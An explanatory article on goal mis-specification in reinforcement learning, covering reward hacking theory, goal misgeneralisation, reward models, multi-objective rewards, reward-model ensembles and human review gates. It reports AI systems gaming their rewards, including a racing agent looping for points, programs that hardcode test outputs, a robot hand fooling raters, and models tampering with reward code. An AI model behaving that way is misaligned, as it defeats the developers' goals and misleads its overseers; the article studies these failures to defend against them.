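# Multi-objective reward design and human review gates as defences against goal mis-specification in AI systems

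## What is goal mis-specification, and where do the two defences act?

Goal mis-specification is a mismatch between the objective developers train an AI system on and what they want it to do. The problem is most serious in reinforcement learning, where a system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Developers have to base the score on something a computer can measure, which usually leaves out part of what they care about. Multi-objective reward design builds the score from several parts, in the hope that behaviour which serves one part at the expense of the others will no longer score well. Human review gates are fixed points before release at which people examine the score and the trained system, and can stop or change either.

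### Reward, return and a boat race

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a system uses to choose its actions or responses. Each action receives a numerical reward, and the return is the total reward over one episode, such as a single game or one answered question. Training adjusts the policy to increase its average return. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write the average return of a policy π as J(π) and allow later rewards to count for less than earlier ones.

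The training procedure does not refer to anyone's intentions. The true reward measures what the designers want, but it usually cannot be used in training because nobody knows how to compute it. Designers therefore train on a proxy reward, which they can measure and expect to rise and fall with the true reward.

The standard illustration of goal mis-specification comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect this aim and put the game into an internal benchmark for racing. The trained agent circled in an isolated lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the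 same three targets and timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Here the true reward is something like finishing well, and the proxy is the game score. OpenAI borrowed this score from the game's makers, who had written it for human players, who mostly want to race anyway. DeepMind (2020) explained the failure as a case of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. These extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they take a "potential-based" form, in which, roughly, a loop back to the same position earns nothing overall, whereas the game's targets gave points on every lap.

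### When can a proxy be hacked?

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower, or fail to raise, the true reward. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of when this is possible. Two reward functions, with values J₁ and J₂, form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means that the proxy and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. In the boat example, one policy finishes the course and the other circles in the lagoon.

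Their smaller example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at one point, but the proxy gives a point only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone therefore scores higher on the proxy (1 point) than cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), although the owner prefers the latter, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy also gives one point for the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no such reversal exists among the eight sets of rooms the robot could clean.

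That second result no longer holds if the robot can act at random some of the time. One policy might then clean only the attic, on half of all days, while another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The proxy scores these policies 0.5 and 0, but their values to the owner are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy again ranks them in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is safe from such reversals only if it ranks every policy just as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equal. Practically every useful proxy is therefore hackable. A related theorem concerns how much harm can follow when a proxy omits attributes that people value.

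The same researchers stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Their definition also counts reversals that training is very unlikely to reach, such as a dishwashing robot that scores badly at the dishes because it is solving climate change instead. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a less strict test in *Correlated Proxies*, which starts from a baseline policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under that baseline counts as hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline does. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether optimising the proxy leaves things worse than before. But the test requires a sensible baseline, and there may not be one for a new kind of system.

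The older name for the phenomenon is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure. In several experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then collapsed as the proxy kept rising, so a system can pass a check early in training and still fail later. They advise developers to use learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and to validate that policy before deploying it. This supports human review, because inspecting the proxy alone cannot rule out a later collapse in the true reward.

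### A wrong reward, or a right reward and a wrong goal

An AI system can learn an unwanted goal even when its reward is correct, if that goal also fits the training data. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which matched what the designers wanted. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere for testing, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

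*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a starker case. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it trained beside an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the reward.

The usage of "mis-specification" and "misgeneralisation" is not quite settled. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, ties misgeneralisation to an "underspecified" objective, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) names under-specification as a frequent cause of mis-specification. A practical way to tell them apart is to check how much reward the bad behaviour earns. The boat earned more by circling in the lagoon than it would have by finishing, so its reward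 was mis-specified. The CoinRun agent earned nothing by running past the coin, so its failure was misgeneralisation.

Additional reward terms can correct a wrong reward, but they do little against misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, a penalty for reaching the far wall without the coin would hardly ever have applied during training, because the coin stood beside that wall in every training level. The agent would have learned much the same thing. By contrast, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result. A reviewer who read only the reward would have found nothing wrong, but one who watched the trained agent on altered levels would have seen the problem, and would have caught the boat's as well. Human review can therefore address both faults, provided that it covers the system's behaviour in conditions unlike those of training.

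The two can also occur together. Google DeepMind researchers discuss an experiment in which language models were trained in settings that rewarded minor faults, such as telling users what they want to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward.

### How language models get their rewards

A language model's "action" is a response to a prompt, which has no built-in score as a game does. Developers use two substitutes. One is a reward model, a separate model trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes the procedure in three steps: collect people's judgements of sample outputs, often as a choice between two responses; fit the reward model to reproduce those judgements; then train the language model to score well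 by the reward model. The resulting score is a proxy for a proxy, because people can misjudge outputs and the reward model can mispredict their judgements. In a robotics experiment the paper describes, a robotic hand learned to place itself in the line of sight to an object instead of reaching for it, because the human raters saw only flat images and could not tell the difference.

The other substitute is an automatic grader, a program that checks the response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer and runs code against test cases. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek kept reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large training runs. It did use them for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

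Graders can also leave parts of an answer unchecked. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model had to turn six digits into a twelve-digit answer by a fixed rule. The grader checked only the last two digits, so an answer with only those two correct earned the same reward as a fully correct one.

DeepSeek also combined rewards, adding a score for correctness to an equally weighted score for putting the reasoning in the required format. It later added a score for the proportion of words in the intended language, because the model had been mixing English and Chinese. This addition made the model slightly worse at its tasks but made its reasoning easier to read. Each separately measured score is a reward term. The term that measures the main task is the primary reward, and the others are auxiliary rewards. A term's weight is the number it is multiplied by before the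 terms are added together.

A coding assistant shows how quickly this becomes delicate. Suppose its developers want code that works, is short and is safe to run. They might measure correctness as the share of tests passed, brevity by counting lines, and safety with a reward model trained to recognise security flaws, and then train on

R = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × brevity + w₃ × safety.

Every term in the reward is an imperfect proxy. A program can pass the tests without solving the problem, a short program can be unreadable, and the safety model will miss some unsafe code. The weights matter as much as the terms. If w₂ is too large, the length penalty for including a security check may exceed the safety penalty for leaving it out.

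Training turns these rewards into changes to the policy. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, the grader scores them all, and each response receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward of the response − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

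The advantage sets how strongly training reinforces the response, or discourages it if the advantage is negative. Suppose the coding assistant writes four programs and the developers reward only passing the tests, so the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one of the two passing programs just contains the expected outputs of the tests, it receives the same +1 as the one that solves the problem. If all four programs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

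The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses score alike. When one response in sixteen passes, its advantage is about 3.9, compared with 1 for each passing response when half pass. A rare hack on a hard problem is therefore strongly reinforced. With several reward terms, the same division can also distort the weights the designers chose.

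### From writing the reward to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose system in stages, from data collection and pre-training through post-training to integration, release and monitoring. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, where developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. A review gate is a point before release at which people examine the reward, the training or the model and can stop or change it. The table follows the coding assistant from the first description of its task to release.

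| Stage | What the developers do | Where the defences enter |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Describe the code they want: correct, short, safe | Review gate: does the description fit what users need? |
| Reward design | Choose a measure and a weight for each property | Reward terms enter; review gate on measures and weights |
| Training | Update the policy on the combined reward | Reward terms steer the updates; reviewers read samples and can halt the run |
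| Testing | Try the model on tasks unlike those in training | Review gate on the model's behaviour |
| Release | Put the model into a product | Final review gate: release, retrain or hold back |

Reviewers need some idea of what the designers wanted that is independent of the specification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by more than 100 contributors, separates validation, which means checking whether a specification meets the needs of users, developers or society, from verification, which means checking whether the system works as specified. A system can pass verification even if its specification is wrong. The racing boat would have passed, since its score was excellent, and a review gate that only confirmed a high reward would have missed the error.

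Review gates are separate from human approval of single actions while a system is in use, which is not the subject here. The Singapore document's companion report on AI agents likewise puts validated deployment under testing and human oversight under operation. If the coding assistant has to ask its user before deleting a file, the user's answer decides only what happens to that file. It does not change the reward or the policy, and the next user gets the same request.

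## Why might several reward terms be safer than one?

An extra reward term can cover something the first one left out. Several terms together might describe a goal that no single number can. If different people write the terms, a mistake by one of them may do less damage.

### What happens to the things a reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about a set of attributes of the world but can include only some of them in a machine's objective. The person's true utility rises with every attribute, but all of them draw on the same limited resources, so once those resources are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. The machine keeps changing the world to raise this proxy objective, which contains no penalty for running down the omitted attributes.

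Their example is a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the page. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use revenue and engagement quality as a proxy and optimise those. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system takes resources from diversity and well-being. The same eventually happens if the proxy is any other pair of attributes.

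Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy reward ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy reward, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible value may be tolerable. True utility falls without limit under two conditions:

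- For every level of utility u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. For any level of utility, however low, there is some depth such that an omitted attribute able to sink below it will bring utility down to that level.

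If the first condition holds, the result applies to every continuous proxy that increases with its attributes, however the machine optimises. If the condition does not hold, there is at least one such proxy to which the result does not apply. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition. The gains from the attributes in the proxy then shrink towards zero, while the losses in other attributes continue.

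Suppose the recommender starts with 5 units of each of its four attributes, which is the best possible mix and has a true utility of 20, and that no attribute can fall below zero. If the proxy rewards only revenue, the system ends with 10 units of revenue and none of the others, so true utility falls to 10. Adding engagement quality to the proxy gives about 7.1 units of each, or 14.1 in total. Adding diversity as well raises the total to 17.3, and it stays at 20 only with all four terms. Each added term reduces the loss, but the floor at zero keeps the loss small. If well-being could keep falling, and kept freeing resources as it fell, a proxy with the other three terms would still ruin it.

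An added term protects the attribute it measures but leaves the rest exposed, perhaps more than before, because the new term competes for the same resources. The model understates the designer's difficulty by assuming that each named attribute is measured perfectly, and overstates it by letting optimisation run forever, whereas real training stops.

Adding reward terms can also harm the main task. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. They asked one small model for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, it worked through the problem in 205 tokens (the word fragments that models write in) and got it right. After training on the sum of the two rewards, it gave only an 8-token answer, which was wrong. Both rewards measured something the designers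 wanted, but brevity was much easier to achieve.

### Penalties for side effects

Nobody can list everything that people value, so some researchers have tried to cover the omissions with one general term, a penalty for changing the world more than the task requires. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if the machine holds every omitted attribute at its starting value and the proxy scores the named attributes as the person would, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But they point out that the machine must then avoid disturbing a large set of attributes that nobody has identified. Their other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at intervals.

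One way round this is to penalise the loss of options. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe a method that Turner and colleagues call attainable utility preservation. The agent receives

R = R_task − λ × Impact(s, a),

where s is the current state, a is the action and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the version that Krasheninnikov and colleagues use, which counts only losses,

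Impact(s, a) = average over r of max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0).

Here each r is another reward that the agent might later have to pursue. Q_r(s, a) is the total reward of kind r that the agent could collect after taking action a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty therefore measures how much an action reduces the agent's ability to collect these other rewards.

The test environment is a small simulated kitchen, where the agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps is reversible. Suppose there is one jar of flour, delay carries no penalty, and there are three other rewards, each giving one point for a different dish. Making dough rules out pasta, so it loses one point under one of the three rewards and has an impact of 1/3. Making pasta rules out cake and toast, so its impact is 2/3. An agent with no clear instructions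 would do better to start with dough, or to leave the flour alone.

The method needs a set of rewards r that would reflect the important losses, though not a list of everything people value. If none of the rewards depends on clean air, the agent may not be penalised for polluting it. If the penalty strength λ is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty has no effect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also note that a penalty inside the reward discourages any plan that will eventually have a large impact, even if its first steps are harmless. They apply the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action, so the agent can begin such a plan and pause before the step that destroys an option.

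More fundamentally, side effects are awkward to express as an ordinary reward because such a reward scores what happens, whereas avoiding side effects can depend on what could still happen. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which requires the agent to keep a return possible but not to make one. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. They proved that for any one environment there is an ordinary reward that captures a given modal task, but that, trivial cases aside, no single reward captures it in every environment. To write the reward for this example by hand, the designer would have to work out every state from which the agent can still reach the start. Attainable utility preservation avoids this work by having the agent estimate what it can still achieve.

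### Can one number express the goal?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a scalar reward, a single number at each step. In one of their examples, an agent gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to navigate to beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, or set up a company. They accepted that an agent may have several objectives, but held that a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and that methods designed for several objectives solve only special cases.

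Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that scalar reward is the special case, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. They argued for giving the agent a vector, with a number for each objective, and a utility function that defines how to trade the objectives off. They noted that animals respond to pain at once but can tolerate hunger for hours or days, which suggests to them that evolution did not combine the two drives into one signal. They also argued that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adjust quickly when people's priorities change, while an agent that has seen only the combined score has to learn again. On safety, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley remarked in a related essay that the pebble collector resembles the paper-clip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment about a machine that pursues one trivial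 goal at the expense of everything else.

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A weighted sum of Markov rewards is also Markov, so one suitably chosen reward can express anything that a weighted sum of twenty can. Separate terms may be easier to write and check, but to express more than a single Markov reward can, a designer has to combine them in some other way or give the agent a memory of the past.

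*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) identifies simple tasks that no Markov reward can capture. One is to always move in the same direction across a grid, where any direction will do. A smaller example shows why. An agent has the same two actions available in each of two states, and its task is to choose a different action in each state. Two policies do this, and the reward must make both optimal. Since the two policies differ in each state, both actions must be equally good there. But then choosing the same action in both states is also optimal, which the task forbids.

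These cases are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a task in a finite environment or determines that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting it found sets that no reward could express. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. This is a practical concern for a system trained in one environment and deployed in another.

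Skalse and Abate showed that a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining the average returns of several reward terms only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. This excludes, for example, maximising the worst-performing term or putting the terms in strict order of priority. It also excludes a rule that the developers of a coding assistant might well want, which is to be as brief as possible while keeping the average share of tests passed above 95 percent. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking to match because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also guide it sensibly among the others. If only one particular policy has to come out best, a Markov reward can always be found, provided that policy always takes the same action in the same state.

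Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, gave a complete list of requirements. They start from a designer's preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. One Markov reward can represent these preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms:

1. *Completeness.* The designer can compare any two lotteries, even if only to be indifferent between them.
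2. *Transitivity.* Preferences do not go round in circles.
3. *Independence.* A preference for A over B survives when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery C.
4. *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal indifference.* Putting the same first step in front of two histories rescales the difference in value between them by a fixed discount factor, which depends only on that step.

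Goals with several objectives tend to break the independence or continuity axiom. Bowling and colleagues mention a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Suppose its owner wants the fastest service whose average safety score is not negative. Route A scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, route B scores 2 and −1, and route C scores 0 and 1. The owner prefers A to B because B fails the safety limit. Now suppose the taxi tosses a coin each morning and takes route C if it lands heads. If it takes A on the other days, it averages 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for safety. If it takes B instead, it averages 1 and 0. Both plans meet the limit, so the owner now prefers the faster one, which uses B. Mixing C equally into both options has reversed the owner's preference. This breaks independence, so no single Markov reward can represent the owner's preferences.

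This may show a limit of scalar rewards, or it may show that the goal was badly stated. An owner who thinks route B is too dangerous to use every day may not want it used every other day either. A limit that applies to each trip would be closer to what that owner means, and a single reward can approximate it with a heavy penalty for each unsafe trip. But some goals are about averages, such as a limit on a fleet's total emissions.

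| Goal | Can one Markov reward express it? |
|---|---|
| A fixed weighted sum of several terms | Yes |
| Always move in the same direction, whichever it is | No, unless the state records earlier moves |
| Be as fast as possible while average safety meets a limit | No |
| Take a certain 5 points over an even chance of 11 | Not in general, unless the state records the points so far |
| Always be able to return to the start | Only with a separate reward for each environment |

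A developer who scores a language model once per response can make brevity count only if the code passes its tests. This rule is not a weighted sum, but it gives each response a single number, so ordinary training can use it. Skalse and Abate's result does not rule this out, because it concerns rules that apply to average returns over many episodes.

The more flexible methods also have drawbacks. An agent that must meet a threshold over a whole episode needs to know how much of each reward it has collected, so designers add this record to the state. A reward that exists only in the training simulator would then no longer be enough, as the title of *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) indicates. In their essay, Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that multi-objective methods generally need more computation and are less well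 developed. They also report that, in their work on side effects, finding a safe policy for some problems took much more tuning with a single combined reward than with separate ones. This practical argument for separate rewards seems stronger than the one from expressive power, at least for goals that a weighted sum can describe.

### Do separately written rewards fail separately?

In the designs discussed so far, one designer writes all the terms, each for a different property. *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, a funding application on Manifund by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, instead proposes having several people write rewards for the same task. Each practitioner would write a reward from a description of the task, and the agent would combine the rewards by some rule, such as taking the median or the worst score.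 The researchers would then compare this agent with agents trained on each person's reward alone, in environments where they know the true reward but keep it out of training. They planned to begin with an existing set of rewards written by human designers, collect more from about 100 paid participants, and later try rewards written by language models.

The idea depends on designers making different mistakes. Suppose each of three designers has a 10 percent chance of scoring some behaviour wrongly, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If all three always make the same errors, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, so the extra designers add nothing. In an intermediate case, each designer still has a 10 percent chance of error, but the task misleads all three in 5 percent of cases and their remaining errors are independent. The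 majority is then wrong about 5.8 percent of the time, mostly because of the shared error, which hiring more designers would not remove.

The Manifund application lists strongly correlated errors as one way the project could fail, but calls this very unlikely, citing an analysis of reward design by Booth and colleagues (2023). The project's three researchers do not appear to have published results by December 2026. The closest published work is *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which a designer writes a separate reward for each of several training environments and an algorithm treats each reward as evidence about the true one. The paper tested this method in user studies. The designer no longer has to find one reward that suits every environment, but a designer's misconception can still appear in all of the rewards.

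Software engineers have tested a similar premise. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads simulated radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, from a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to correct. Each of their 27 programs had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

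Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as at boundary conditions, even when they never speak to each other.

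Supporters of the method criticised the result, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one assumption, the independence of failures, and had not shown that voting is useless. Butler and Finelli later argued, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no feasible experiment could establish independence for software that must almost never fail. The question is current again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, as *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes.

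Reward designers may well be more alike than the students were. The students could find the right answer in their specification, whereas a reward designer has to guess what the task description leaves out. If the description doesn't mention the vase on the table, all the designers may forget it. Knight and Leveson made a related point about earlier work in which one person had written the specification in three different languages. Any misunderstanding that person had could appear in all three versions.

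### Ensembles of reward models

Ensembles of reward models, which combine the models' scores, offer a more direct test. In 2023, Coste and colleagues argued from experiments with synthetic preference labels that ensembles effectively reduce reward hacking. Later that year, in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences and reached a more qualified conclusion.

In one study, researchers pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times to act as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed much more when comparing outputs from a system under optimisation. When picking the best of 16 summaries, two reward models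 built on different pretrained copies made different choices more than half the time.

An ensemble of reward models is useful because its members disagree. If one model wrongly gives a high score to an off-topic answer, the others can lower the combined score. Ensembles of five did better than single models, and they did better still when their members differed in pretraining rather than only in fine-tuning. But all the members shared some errors, which the systems being trained learned to exploit. Systems trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants trained to be helpful gave formulaic answers.

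The models in these experiments are now old and small, with at most 3 billion parameters, but the limit observed does not depend on model size. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives this limit mathematically. As an ensemble grows, the independent errors of its members cancel, and the policy trained on it approaches the one that is best for their average reward. The hacking disappears if that average equals the true reward, but if the members share a bias, the policy converges on the biased goal just as reliably. Li and colleagues also noted in October 2026 that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because their members share systematic errors.

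If language models write the independent rewards, as planned, several rewards from one model would resemble the ensembles with shared pretraining, which were the less diverse kind. Using models from different companies should help, though their training data overlap and they may have learned the same tendencies.

### When two rewards disagree

Even if errors are partly independent, someone has to decide what the agent does when the rewards conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A system that learns from her words will be confident that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices will be confident that she prefers cake. The standard statistical method multiplies the two sources of evidence. When they strongly support different rewards, every candidate reward is very improbable under one of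 them, and the result is likely to be meaningless. At least one source has been interpreted using a wrong assumption, so the researchers want the agent to become less certain.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, combines the behaviour that the two rewards produce instead of averaging the rewards themselves. It simulates an agent pursuing each reward, mixes the resulting runs in a random proportion, and finds a single reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this many times gives a range of plausible rewards. The researchers proved that an agent following any reward in this range will do at least as well, by the true reward, as it would by following the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is modest, because both originals may be bad.

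In the simulated kitchen, one reward gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 points for toast, and both give 1 point for pasta. Under the basic method, the agent should make dough, which can be used for cake or toast, and then stop until it knows more. A more cautious variant treats each number in each reward as possibly wrong, independently of the others, so Alice might want neither cake nor toast. The agent therefore leaves the flour untouched so that it can still make pasta. This caution makes the agent harder to mislead but less useful, and which method is better depends on how much one trusts what the rewards agree on.

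Both variants treat disagreement as a reason to wait. Engineers have used pairs of programs in the same way. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever two separately written programs gave different results, and an Airbus A310 control system that disconnected if its two programs' results differed too much for too long. Neither system had to work out which program was right. At a review gate, separately written rewards could similarly pick out the behaviours on which the designers disagree, so that people can look at those first. They would not reveal a mistake that all the designers had made.

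## What does a weighted sum of rewards do, and what can replace it?

Developers with several reward terms still need a rule for turning them into one number. Any such rule is a scalarisation, and the usual one is a weighted sum. Suppose developers score a coding assistant from 0 to 10 on correctness and on safety, and training could produce any of three policies:

- A scores (10, 0). Its programs work but are full of security holes.
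- B scores (4, 4). Its programs are mediocre in both respects.
- C scores (0, 10). Its programs are secure but do not work.

The weighted sum is

score = w × correctness + (1 − w) × safety,

with w between 0 and 1. A scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w), and B scores 4 whatever the weight. Since either w or 1 − w is at least a half, A or C always scores at least 5, so no weighted sum ever selects B.

A graph with correctness on one axis and safety on the other shows why. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on w. Maximising the score means sliding this line outwards until it touches the last available policy. B lies below the straight line between A and C, so the sliding line always reaches A or C last. If B scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line between A and C, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

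B is still Pareto-optimal among the three, meaning that neither of the others does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call the set of all Pareto-optimal policies the Pareto front, and the set that some weighted sum can select the convex hull. Here all three policies are in the front, but only A and C are in the hull.

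The example also shows that a small change in a weight can abruptly change the best policy, which is C at w = 0.49 and A at w = 0.51. A developer who finds the programs unsafe and raises the safety weight slightly may see no change or a complete reversal. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the reward for an objective need not double the result, and that developers who adjust a reward by trial and error see only a few of the possible policies. They cite research on a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first researchers got acceptable results from one hand-made reward, but a later study found better policies by trying several utility functions.

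### Good on average, or good every time

The case against weighted sums looks weaker if the assistant can switch between policies. By following A half the time and C the other half, it averages (5, 5), which beats B on both objectives. More generally, Hayes and colleagues explain that developers who allow random mixing can build every Pareto-optimal average from policies that weighted sums can find.

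But no user receives the average program. Half get one with security holes, and the other half get one that does not work. If every program has to be acceptable, B is the best of the three, but a weighted sum does not select it.

The choice between the two views comes down to where the developers apply their utility function u, which gives the value of any combination of scores. Writing R for the scores from one episode and E for the average over episodes, they can maximise either

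u(E[R]), the utility of the average return, or

E[u(R)], the average utility of each episode's return.

The literature calls the first "scalarised expected returns" and the second "expected scalarised returns". If u is the lower of the two scores, alternating between A and C is worth 5 by the first measure, because both average scores are 5, but 0 by the second, because A and C each have one score of zero. B is worth 4 by both. If u is a weighted sum, the two measures always agree, so a developer who uses a weighted sum cannot express the difference between them.

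Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible about starting times, early days make up for late ones and only the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter has to be on time every day. They also point out that randomness is sometimes unacceptable in itself. For example, a reservoir should not be run on a policy that might flood the town below, however good its other results. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an extreme example, in which one policy averages 50 percent more on both objectives than another but has zero utility in every episode.

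A third possibility is to apply the utility at each step, before adding anything up. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) compares all three in a simulated workplace, where three employees of differing skill share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. The most skilled worker takes in about 17.5 units a day on the worst task, and the least skilled about 56. The utilities fall steeply once a worker's dose passes about 25 units in a day or 400 in a 30-day month.

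Applying the utility to each day kept the workers on tasks that matched their skills. By the researchers' figures, this gives the most skilled worker about 525 units a month, well over the monthly limit. Applying it to each month made the workers rotate, which kept everyone's total near 400 but sometimes broke the daily limit. Applying it to the average over many months kept two workers under the limit but not the third. Training on the product of the three utilities exposed the third worker even more.

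Mertens and colleagues present this as an illustration, with only three runs of each method, and suggest that the employer needs more staff or better protection. A non-linear rule can still allow the kind of trade-off that the designer wanted to prevent. Here, each utility added up the three workers' scores, so good results for two of them could offset a bad result for the third.

### Rules that penalise imbalance

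Several rules give extra importance to whichever objective is doing worst. The table shows the results of applying five rules to the example. The last column shows the scores for the average result of alternating evenly between A and C.

| Rule | How it combines the two scores | A or C | B | A and C alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Mean of the two | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Maximin | Lower score only | 0 | 4 | 5 |
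| Nash welfare | Square root of their product | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Generalised Gini | 0.8 × lower + 0.2 × higher | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Variance penalty | Mean − 0.1 × variance | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |

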